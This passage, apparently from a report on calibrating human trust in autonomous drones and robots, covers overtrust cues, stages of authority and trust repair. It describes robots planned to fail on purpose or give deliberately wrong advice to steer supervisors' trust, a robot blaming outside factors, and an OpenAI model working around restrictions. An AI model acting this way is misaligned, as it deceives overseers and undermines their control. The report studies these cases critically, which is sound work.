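3. If the operator chooses the machine when working by hand would be more accurate, flag the choice as overtrust.
4. If at least one of the previous two choices also had a flag, show a cue.

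Undertrust is the reverse of overtrust: the operator works by hand although the machine would do better. Suppose a supervisor handles 85 per cent of obstacles correctly by hand and the drone handles 77 per cent in glare, so leaving the drone in control is overtrust. If the supervisor does this on the first and third approaches but takes over on the second, the cue appears on the third.

This definition of overtrust is narrower than the usual one. A supervisor who expects the drone to succeed 99 per cent of the time in clear light, when the true figure is 97, overtrusts it slightly by the usual definition. The method would not flag this, because the drone is still better than the supervisor and should stay in control.

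Okamura and Yamada tested the method online with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90 per cent of the time until a thunderstorm began after the sixth checkpoint, then 50 per cent. An on-screen indicator showed its reliability throughout. When participants examined the pictures themselves, they were right about 80 per cent of the time before the storm and slightly more often during it.

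The control group received no cues. The other groups received one of four cues when the method detected overtrust: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." The storm results below cover the tenth to fifteenth checkpoints.

| Cue | People | Inspected by hand before storm | Inspected by hand during storm | d′ during storm | Correct during storm |
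|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Red triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

All four groups with cues inspected by hand significantly more during the storm than before it, while the control group did not. Only the written message produced a significantly higher rate of manual inspection than no cue. It also significantly improved d′, a measure of how well the person and drone together told potholes from clear road.

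The groups did not differ significantly in the share of correct answers, although the written-message group had the highest. Its advantage was about as large as the change in behaviour should produce. Inspecting 63 per cent of pictures by hand at 86 per cent accuracy, and leaving the rest to a drone that is right half the time, would give 73 per cent correct, compared with 58 per cent for the control group's choices. The experiment may have been too small to confirm a real improvement.

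It also doesn't show whether the cues corrected people's trust, because participants may just have obeyed a message that told them their choice was poor. An organisation could test this by showing its supervisors the message in a simulator when the drone is working well. A supervisor who then takes over is following the message without judging the drone.

The sample is another weakness. The researchers excluded 78 of the 194 participants for not getting far enough, mostly because they had flown the drone off course and run out of time. If the cues affected who finished, the remaining groups are not fully comparable. Okamura and Yamada's *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* reports a later experiment with 70 people, in which a simple cue improved calibration for both overtrust and undertrust.

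The control group's behaviour seems to contradict McGuirl and Sarter's result, since a continuous display helped the pilots but a reliability indicator did not change what this group did. The pilots were experts who flew 28 approaches and could feel the aircraft respond. Okamura and Yamada's participants had only a few minutes in the storm and never learned the correct answers. Okamura and Yamada's explanation is that participants may have seen the indicator fall without working out what it meant for their next choice.

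The first step of the method is the hardest to carry out with a working drone. Okamura and Yamada knew their drone's accuracy because they had set it. In real use, they suggest estimating the drone's accuracy from sensor models and the operator's from practice runs. The method also treats accuracy as the only reason to choose the machine, but an operator may choose it to save time. To account for this, Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying the operator's estimated accuracy by a factor below 1 when the operator has other work to do.

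Another method, Pred-RC, decides when to show a person a cue about the machine's confidence. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes the program as comparing the probability that the person will rely on the machine with the cue and without it. This avoids interrupting people with cues that would not affect their reliance.

### Tracking both kinds of trust as the system runs

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) tried to estimate the person's trust and the machine's trustworthiness together. Fifteen people used a chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law. After each answer, the program updated its estimate of the person's trust, giving about 85 per cent of the weight to whether they accepted the answer and the rest to their ratings. It estimated the chatbot's trustworthiness from evidence about its performance that a researcher entered. When the two estimates,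 on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, the screen showed a warning or a reassurance.

The researchers also introduced flaws into some answers without telling participants. Over 144 steps, the chatbot's performance declined 25 times, and the estimate of the person's trust did not change in 16 of those cases. The warnings also had little effect. When a warning to check the output appeared alone while the person was overtrusting the chatbot, estimated trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps.

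Some of this inaction was reasonable. In one session, a flaw lowered the chatbot's score from 0.925 to 0.73, but the person's trust was about 0.66, so they had no need to trust it less. The trust estimate may also have been too coarse to register some lost trust, because it depended so heavily on acceptance. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes an experiment in which, after an AI made errors, people's reliance on it fell less than their trust ratings.

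Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap between people's trust and the program's score for the chatbot in all six cases of overtrust where it was tried. Adding a supplementary explanation did so in only one of four. But the program counted a correction as evidence in the chatbot's favour, which automatically raised the score. The gap narrowed because the score rose, so people did not have to become more cautious. Their trust increased in three of the six cases.

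The starting values caused a further problem. Ding and colleagues set the chatbot's initial score to 0.925, its result on a general benchmark, while participants' initial trust averaged 0.658, so every session began in apparent undertrust before anyone had asked a question. The gap exceeded the threshold on 103 of the study's 144 steps. Wischnewski and colleagues describe this mismatch of scales. It could lead an organisation to tell wary supervisors to relax with no evidence that they were wrong. Ding and colleagues' study had few participants, and a researcher chose when to intervene, so it is better evidence about the design of such programs than about how people respond to them.

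### Planning with a model of trust

The methods so far change what a person sees, but a robot can also change its own actions. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues use a partially observable Markov decision process, a method of planning when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the person's trust. The robot estimates trust much as OPTIMo does, from its own successes and failures and the person's interventions. It then predicts how possible sequences of actions would affect trust and later interventions, and chooses the sequence with the highest expected total reward.

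In the experiment, a robot arm cleared a table, and a person could step in to take each object instead. The person and robot scored points as a team, as shown below. The last column gives the chance of success above which letting the robot try earns more points on average than stepping in.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
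| Water bottle (three) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 | 67% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 75% |

Someone who thinks the robot succeeds 70 per cent of the time should let it take the bottles and the can but not the glass. The trust-aware robot therefore started with the bottles and left the glass until last, whereas a robot that ignored trust started with the glass, which was worth most.

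In an online experiment, 201 people watched videos and stepped in 31 per cent less often for the glass and 54 per cent less often for the can when the robot planned around their trust than when it did not. In an experiment with 20 people and a real robot, the reductions were 71 per cent for the glass and 100 per cent for the can. Team scores were significantly higher in both experiments. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots, so the gain seems to have come from leaving the glass until people trusted the robot enough. However, the robot never failed in these experiments, so every intervention was a mistake and more reliance could only help.

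Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that would drop the glass 90 per cent of the time. Letting it try would lose the team 7.8 points on average, so the best outcome was for the person to step in. They also allowed the robot to fail on purpose and made the bottles worth less. The plan with the highest expected score had the robot start with the can to test the person's trust. If the person did not step in, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles, which lowered trust enough that the person would probably take the glass.

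A second simulated robot planned to maximise trust instead of the team's score. Over 10,000 simulated runs, it scored worse, averaging −1.65 points compared with −1.36 for the robot that maximised the score. The difference was statistically significant, but with so many runs that shows only that the model's two plans differ. The researchers did not test deliberate failures on people, who might react differently if they realised what the robot was doing.

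### When managing trust becomes manipulation

When the robot drops a bottle on purpose, it gives the person a false impression of how it handles bottles, which leads them to the right decision about the glass. A system that manages its supervisor's trust can mislead them in this way whenever doing so improves the score.

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a person and a robot searching a series of sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear, which takes time but prevents injury. The simulation treats trust as the probability that the person follows this advice. It compares two models of what people do when they don't follow it. In the "disuse" model they use their own judgement, while in the "reverse psychology" model they do the opposite of what the robot advises.

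The effect of honest advice at a single site shows why the assumption matters. Let q be the probability that the person's own judgement matches the robot's assessment of the best action.

| Model | Chance of the best action after honest advice | After the opposite advice |
|---|---|---|
| Disuse | t + (1 − t)q | (1 − t)q |
| Reverse psychology | t | 1 − t |

Honest advice works better at any level of trust above zero under the disuse model, but under the reverse psychology model, the opposite advice works better whenever trust is below 0.5. Under that model, if trust is 0.2, a person advised to wear the gear does so 20 per cent of the time, while a person advised against it wears it 80 per cent of the time. Planning over a whole mission strengthens the incentive to give bad advice, since bad advice lowers trust further and makes the person's contrary response more predictable. In simulation,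 the robot deliberately gave wrong advice when trust was low. Guo, Shi and Yang warn that this may help in the short term but could eventually lead people to stop using the robot.

Their remedy changes the robot's reward:

reward = mission reward + λ × (1 if the action raises trust, otherwise 0)

The bonus λ is positive and shrinks as the mission goes on, so it rewards the robot most for gaining trust early. In the simulations, this helped establish trust without a significant loss of performance.

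Guo, Shi and Yang's result depends on the unproven assumption that people do the opposite of what the robot advises. They cite evidence of reverse psychology between people but tested no human participants with the robot, which is a fair reason to doubt that this particular trick would work. The objection to trust-aware planning still stands, because Chen and colleagues' robot failed on purpose without that assumption. In both cases the planner had a model of the person's reactions, a score to maximise and a misleading action among its options.

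A bonus for raising trust is also a limited remedy because it rewards unwarranted trust as much as warranted trust, which could encourage people to overtrust a drone that is poor at detecting cables. A large enough gain in the mission score could still outweigh the bonus.

### What to require of the designer

A designer should therefore rule out misleading actions, so that no reward can make them worthwhile. The drone may use the estimate of a supervisor's trust to decide when to show information, how prominently to show it, and how to order tasks that are safe in any order. It should not use the estimate to change the confidence it reports or the action it recommends, and it should never fail on purpose. Chen and colleagues had their robot arm lower trust by failing, partly because it could not speak. A drone with a map display can instead show that it is unlikely to detect a thin cable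 in the current light.

Engineers can test this requirement by replaying the same sensor data twice, with the supervisor's estimated trust set first to 20 and then to 80 out of 100. The stated confidence and the recommended action should be identical in both replays. A cue may appear in only one of them, but any information it gives the supervisor about the drone should be true in both.

Doing easy tasks first can create unwarranted trust even when the system makes no false statements, so it needs a separate check. For instance, clean approaches to thick pillars do not test how well the drone detects cables. The designer should have to show that the early tasks use the same abilities as the later ones, or else state on the display that they do not.

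The score that the drone maximises should measure the quality and safety of the inspection, not trust ratings or acceptance rates. Supervisors should know that the drone estimates their trust and how it uses the estimate. The log should record each cue, the estimate that triggered it and the evidence about the drone's performance at that moment. Someone other than the designer can then check whether the cues moved supervisors' trust towards the level that the drone's performance justified.

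## Changing the system's authority and repairing trust after errors

Displays and cues are meant to match a supervisor's trust to what the drone can do. An organisation can also change what the drone may do without approval. A new limit takes effect immediately, whatever the supervisor thinks of the drone, but the organisation has to decide what record would justify giving the drone more authority and what would justify reducing it. MITRE suggested following the rules for twin-engine airliners on long routes, which are detailed enough to show what such a scheme involves.

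### How twin-engine airliners gained longer routes

If one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails over the ocean, the crew must reach an airport on the other. The ETOPS rules (originally "extended twin-engine operations") limit how far the aircraft may be from a suitable airport, measured in minutes of flying on one engine. US regulators set the limit at 60 minutes in 1953. As engines improved, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to allow 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008).

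The FAA approves each combination of aircraft and engine, and separately approves each airline that wants to fly it on these routes. Its main measure is the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, averaged over the past 12 months. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the standard for aircraft design, sets a maximum rate for the world fleet, which must normally have flown at least 250,000 engine-hours. Each airline must also monitor its own engines and investigate if their shutdown rate passes a threshold.

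| Permitted diversion | Maximum rate for the world fleet | Airline's rate that triggers an investigation | Chance that the second engine fails during the longest diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 in 17,000 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 in 18,000 (for 330 minutes) |

The last column, which is not part of the rules, is the fleet's maximum rate multiplied by the length of the diversion. The calculation assumes that the remaining engine fails no more often than usual. On that assumption, the stricter rates reduce the risk by more than the longer flights on one engine increase it.

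The count of shutdowns is weaker evidence than it looks. A rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours over 250,000 engine-hours means five shutdowns, and the true rate could plausibly be twice as high. Even with no shutdowns in that time, the upper bound on the true rate would be 0.012, above the maximum for the longest diversions. The FAA also requires the manufacturer to list the circumstances of every shutdown, correct the causes, with some exceptions, and show in a test flight that a crew can safely complete a diversion on one engine and with other serious failures.

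Airlines originally needed 12 months' experience with the aircraft and engine before they could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another 12 months at that distance before they could fly 180 minutes away. The FAA later let them replace this experience with other evidence, and most approvals after that came this way. In 1994, the FAA set conditions under which the Boeing 777 could qualify for 180 minutes as soon as it entered service. Under the current rules for this early approval, a manufacturer tests the engine and flies diversions of the maximum length. It must also report and resolve problems during at least the first 250,000 engine-hours of service.

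MITRE's summary that airlines may fly further as confidence in an engine grows therefore fits the early years of ETOPS better than the later ones. The FAA's later practice is closer to an assurance case, with a commitment to look for problems after approval.

### What can reduce an airline's authority

An airline whose shutdown rate passes the threshold must investigate and report to the FAA within 30 days. The FAA does not revoke an approval solely because the rate is high, partly because a single event can distort a small fleet's rate. Two twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year accumulate 16,000 engine-hours, so one shutdown gives a rate of 0.06, above every threshold in the table. If the investigation finds a systematic fault in the airline's maintenance or operations, the FAA may shorten the diversions it permits.

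A fault in the engine's design can affect every airline that uses it. In 2018 the FAA restricted some Boeing 787s after engine failures and reports of cracked blades. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explains that certain compressor blades vibrated at high thrust, which could fatigue and break them. When one engine stops, the crew normally increases the thrust of the other, so a long diversion would put the remaining engine in the condition most likely to break it. AIN (2018), an aviation news service, reported that the FAA cut the diversion limit for these aircraft from 330 to 140 minutes. The FAA acted without waiting for public comment and called the restriction interim because the manufacturer was still developing a modification.

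This fault violated the assumption behind the table's last column, because engineers could not use shutdown rates from normal flights to predict how the engine would behave during a long diversion. Once engineers understood the mechanism, the FAA had good reason to act without waiting for the rate to rise. An organisation should likewise restrict its drone as soon as engineers find a dangerous weakness, even if the drone has not yet hit anything.

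### Where the analogy fails

Aircraft engineers can often say which parts a modification affects. For some modified versions of an approved aircraft, the FAA lets the manufacturer limit its special tracking of problems to the systems that changed. A retrained obstacle detector can't be divided into changed and unchanged parts this way, because training it to detect thin cables may also change how it responds to pipes.

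Suppose engineers replay 1,000 recorded approaches. The old software mishandled 70 of them and the new version mishandles 60, but 25 of those 60 are approaches the old version handled well. A supervisor who has learned where the old version fails will not expect those 25 failures.

Drones also meet more varied conditions than airliners at cruising altitude, so a good record carries over less well to new routes. Their records are less complete too. An airliner's engine shutdown is always noticed, but a drone flight that missed an undetected cable only by luck can be logged as a success.

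An airliner's two engines can back each other up only if they do not fail together. The FAA therefore tells airlines to avoid doing the same maintenance on both engines during one visit, since the same mistake could disable both. Two copies of the same detector have the same weaknesses, so adding a second copy to the drone would give little protection against a cable that the first cannot detect. A different kind of sensor might detect it.

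### Stages of authority for the drone

The table shows one possible scheme, using the limits chosen before the first flight. The drone's initial tests supported the level of authority in Stage 2.

| Stage | What the drone may do | Evidence needed to enter | When to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose detours for the supervisor to approve | Separate tests of perception and decisions | Ground the drone if it takes a detour without approval |
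| 2 | Choose its own detours above empty water in clear light while the supervisor watches | Trials of the complete system that put its failure rate below 1 in 20 | Three mishandled obstacles in a block of ten approaches, or ten in a hundred |
| 3 | Do the same while the supervisor checks every few minutes and answers alerts | The same failure rate in stage 2 flights, and tests of how often it raises an alert before a failure | The stage 2 triggers, or four obstacles missed without an alert in a hundred approaches |
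| 4 | Fly above an open footpath | An assurance case for the limit of 1 in 10,000 | Any missed cable, until engineers find the cause |

Stage 3 combines two forms of supervision that the National Research Council described. In one, the operator checks at fixed intervals, such as every 15 minutes. In the other, the system alerts the operator when it detects a problem. Alerts alone would not be enough, because the drone cannot alert the operator to a cable it has not detected.

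Flights alone cannot establish the rate required for stage 4, so the organisation would have to either add other protection, such as a different sensor, or close the footpath and stay at stage 3.

The triggers should catch a real decline without constantly demoting a good drone. A drone that mishandles 3 per cent of obstacles would fail at least three times in a block of ten only about once in 360 blocks. If its failure rate rose to 23 per cent, this would happen in about two blocks out of five.

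The evidence for promotion needs the same check. A drone with a 3 per cent failure rate has about a one-in-six chance of completing the 59 clean approaches needed to show that its rate is below 5 per cent. If the trial instead had 800 approaches and allowed up to 29 failures, a drone with a 5 per cent failure rate would be equally unlikely to pass, but the drone with the 3 per cent rate would pass about 87 per cent of the time.

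The organisation must also decide how to count takeovers. Suppose the drone strikes the steel in 6 of 200 approaches, and the supervisor takes over just in time in another 14. Counting only collisions gives a failure rate of 3 per cent, while counting both gives 10 per cent. If the organisation used the lower figure, it would give the drone more authority than its own performance justified, because the supervisor had prevented collisions. Engineers can replay each takeover in a simulator to estimate whether the drone would have avoided the steel, and count the takeover as a failure if they cannot tell.

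Reducing the drone's authority during a flight can overload the supervisor. The National Research Council pointed out that autopilots disengage when they meet certain faults, which can suddenly give the crew more work than they can manage. The drone should therefore stop or retreat along the path it has just flown before asking the supervisor to take control.

A fresh assessment after each software update could follow five steps:

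1. Keep the old version ready so that engineers can restore it.
2. List the functions that the update could affect, and treat a retrained detector as new.
3. Replay recordings of past failures and a random sample of ordinary approaches, and look for approaches that only the new version mishandles.
4. Test decisions in a simulator, since a recording cannot show what the sensors would have detected on a different route.
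5. Fly at stage 1 until the new version has its own evidence for stage 2, and tell supervisors which weaknesses have changed.

### Restoring authority after a pause

In 2026 the AI developer OpenAI had to make a similar decision about an AI agent. Its staff had been using a model that could work for long periods without help. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model sometimes worked around restrictions in ways that the company's tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused internal use, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to follow instructions better over long tasks. It also gave users a clearer view of the model's work and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can stop a session. It then restored limited access.

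To support this decision, OpenAI reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions when it replayed a small set of past cases. It judged the actions they missed to be low in severity. It also reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access.

This evidence supports a cautious return more strongly than wide use. OpenAI did not report the number of cases, the share of unwanted actions caught or the number of sessions since access resumed. With 30 independent sessions, for example, a clean record would show only that the rate of serious failures was below about 10 per cent. The replay also tested the safeguards on the kinds of failure that had prompted them, so it is weak evidence about new kinds. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may act differently each time it is given the same case. Limited access and the power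 to stop a session reduce the harm a wrong decision could do.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger monitoring and containment throughout training. It cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that a forthcoming model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* lists changes including stronger isolation of model-written code and cutting models off from the internet. The Hugging Face incident happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, so it does not show that the safeguards failed in the internal use OpenAI had restored. It does suggest that a clean record in one setting may not carry over to another.

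### When users grant more authority themselves

Users often decide how much authority to give an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can turn on full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

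Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users with around ten sessions. A turn is one continuous stretch of the agent's work. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary.

But interruptions could rise this much without anyone watching more closely. Suppose users interrupt 25 per cent of turns in sessions with automatic approval and none in other sessions. If all sessions are equally long, raising the share of automatic sessions from 20 to 40 per cent would raise interruptions from 5 to 10 per cent of all turns. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action. People who disliked the agent may have stopped using it long before their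 750th session, which would make experienced users look more trusting.

Other figures from the study are somewhat more consistent with calibrated trust. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session. But fatigue or complacency could also reduce interventions, and Anthropic used Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded.

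Habit probably explains part of the change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that repeated requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Someone may switch to automatic approval because they are tired of clicking, without having learned anything about the agent.

The study cannot separate calibration from habit because it does not report how often users stopped the agent when it was wrong and left it alone when it was right. Interruptions are a poor substitute because only 32 per cent of them supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A better study would follow the same people over time and measure how well they tell right actions from wrong ones when the answer is already known to the researchers.

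Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this would add work without necessarily improving safety. The company sells the agent, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but approval fatigue is a problem for the first stage of the drone's scheme. A supervisor who has approved 200 good detours may approve the next without looking. The organisation can check for this by including an occasional bad detour in simulator sessions.

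### What to find out after an error

After an error, the organisation should make the drone safe, save its log and find out what failed before trying to restore trust. Engineers can first check whether the flight stayed within the listed conditions and whether the drone detected the obstacle. They can then repeat the simulator test of decisions using the obstacle's true position. If the planner chooses an acceptable route, perception probably caused the original error. If it still chooses a bad route, the planner needs work, whether or not perception also failed.

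| Finding | What the supervisor should trust less | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| In clear light, the drone did not detect a rope | Its detection of thin obstacles | Reduce its authority near ropes and cables |
| It detected the rope but left too little room | Its choice of detours | Require approval for each detour |
| It missed the rope in glare, a known weakness | Nothing, if the supervisor already expected this | Find out why the flight continued in glare |
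| A gust beyond the permitted wind speed pushed it into the steel | Nothing within the permitted conditions | Improve wind monitoring or lower the limit |

A failure of a kind already seen in testing may justify almost no loss of trust. The drone mishandled 24 of 800 obstacles in its clear-light tests, or 3.0 per cent. One more such failure raises that to 25 of 801, or 3.1 per cent. But if the drone flies into netting, which was not in the tests, that one failure may be the only evidence about netting and should matter much more.

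The organisation then compares the supervisor's trust with the revised estimate of what the drone can do. Repairing trust may be appropriate if it has fallen too far, but the supervisor needs a warning if it has fallen too little.

### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

Research on trust repair has concentrated on four things a machine can say after an error. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an apology as an expression of regret that works by encouraging forgiveness, and an explanation as working by informing people. A denial rejects responsibility, and a promise commits the machine to doing better. The paper calls the experimental results mixed and suggests they may depend on the timing, type, severity and number of errors.

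*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* reports an experiment in which a drone gave civilians wrong advice. Average trust fell from 4.45 to 2.73 and then rose to 3.29, recovering about a third of the loss. Over all three ratings, trust averaged 3.71 in a drone that apologised and 3.26 in one that did not. The apology accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation that the other factors did not explain (η² = 0.119). Trust was also higher in a drone that communicated its uncertainty than in one that did not, at 3.62 compared with 3.36 (η² = 0.112).

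The averages include a rating from before the error, which an apology could not have affected, so these figures do not measure repair alone. A direct test would compare how much trust rose after the error with and without an apology.

How well an apology or explanation repairs trust also depends on the cause the machine gives. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), experiments have found that a robot repairs trust better by apologizing and accepting responsibility than by denying it, and that a denial can be worse than saying nothing. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot deviated from a person's instructions. Blaming outside factors restored trust best, while admitting a failure of integrity restored it least. A designer who cared only about trust would therefore have a reason to make the system blame outside factors such as glare after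 every error, even when its detector was at fault.

It can be hard to tell which part of a message restored trust. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) used a short explanation in which the robot said it had mixed up the room numbers. One of its longer explanations blamed a smudge on the cameras and added that "a staff member has cleaned the lens, so this won't happen again". That message also contains a promise and news of a correction, so if it restored more trust than the short one, the extra detail would be only one possible reason.

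Repair becomes harder when errors continue. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested all four strategies with 240 participants who worked with a robot, according to Innovation Toronto's *Three strikes and you are out!*. After three errors and three attempts at repair, none of the strategies had fully restored trust, the University of Michigan reports, though a strategy can still recover some trust. *When Robots Say No* adds that people may not have had time to regain trust before the next error. An experiment on trust repair needs one group whose robot makes errors and stays silent, and another whose robot makes no errors. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* describes a design with five groups of 80 people, including both of these.

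*WSM-Aware HRI* cites evidence that trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler repairs. A message from the drone such as "I will leave more room next time" is therefore safe only if engineers have changed the planner and tested the change. An explanation such as "I did not detect the rope because of glare" is useful if the log supports it because, unlike an apology alone, it lets the supervisor know when to watch more closely.

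### Trust over a long relationship

Most of these experiments cover a short task, while a supervisor may work with the same drone for years. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (De Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) proposes that people and robots accumulate "relationship equity", a store of goodwill that grows with good experiences and shrinks with bad ones. Two supervisors may therefore react differently to the same collision if one has seen a hundred helpful flights and the other has seen three failures in a week.

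In this theory, repair is half of a larger process. The robot or its designers try to repair trust when it is too low and dampen it when it is too high, for instance by pointing out the robot's limits before it fails. Under this theory, apologizing after every error would be a mistake, because some errors should leave the supervisor more cautious.

De Visser and colleagues propose a model but do not test it experimentally. The results on repeated errors are consistent with a store of goodwill that runs out, but also with people learning that the robot is unreliable. Goodwill also has a disadvantage, because a supervisor who forgives a failure after a long good record may overlook the first sign that an update has weakened the detector.

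### Repairing trust before anyone has fixed the fault

Repairing trust before fixing the fault may encourage people to depend on a machine that will fail again, and each further failure would make the next apology less convincing. Esterwood similarly concludes from his experiment that robots should master a task before they try to repair trust in their ability to do it.

Trust may need repair after an error because a supervisor may lose trust in everything the drone does over a fault that affects only part of its work. In the earlier example, the drone handles 97 per cent of obstacles in clear light and 77 per cent in glare, while the supervisor handles 85 per cent by hand. After a collision in glare, the supervisor might refuse to use the drone at all, even in clear light, where it handles more obstacles than the supervisor does.

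| Who handles the obstacles | Failures per 100 obstacles, 80 in clear light and 20 in glare |
|---|---|
| Supervisor handles all | 15 |
| Drone handles all | 7 |
| Drone in clear light, supervisor in glare | 5.4 |

Restoring the supervisor's trust in clear light would prevent most of the failures, even though the detector has not been fixed. Even an apology that restored trust in every kind of light would reduce the number of failures from 15 to 7. But it would also return the drone to work in glare, where it does worse than the supervisor, and the total does not account for where the most harmful failures happen. It would be better to give an accurate explanation with the results for each kind of light, and to add a rule that stops automatic flight in glare.

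If the collision instead reveals a new fault in clear light, and the drone now handles only 80 per cent of obstacles in those conditions, the supervisor is right to prefer manual control, and any message that restored the old level of trust would cause more failures. An organisation can therefore justify repairing trust while a fault remains only if it knows which conditions the fault affects and has evidence that the drone still performs well in others. Until the organisation has that evidence, the drone should operate with less authority and tell the supervisor what the log records about the error.
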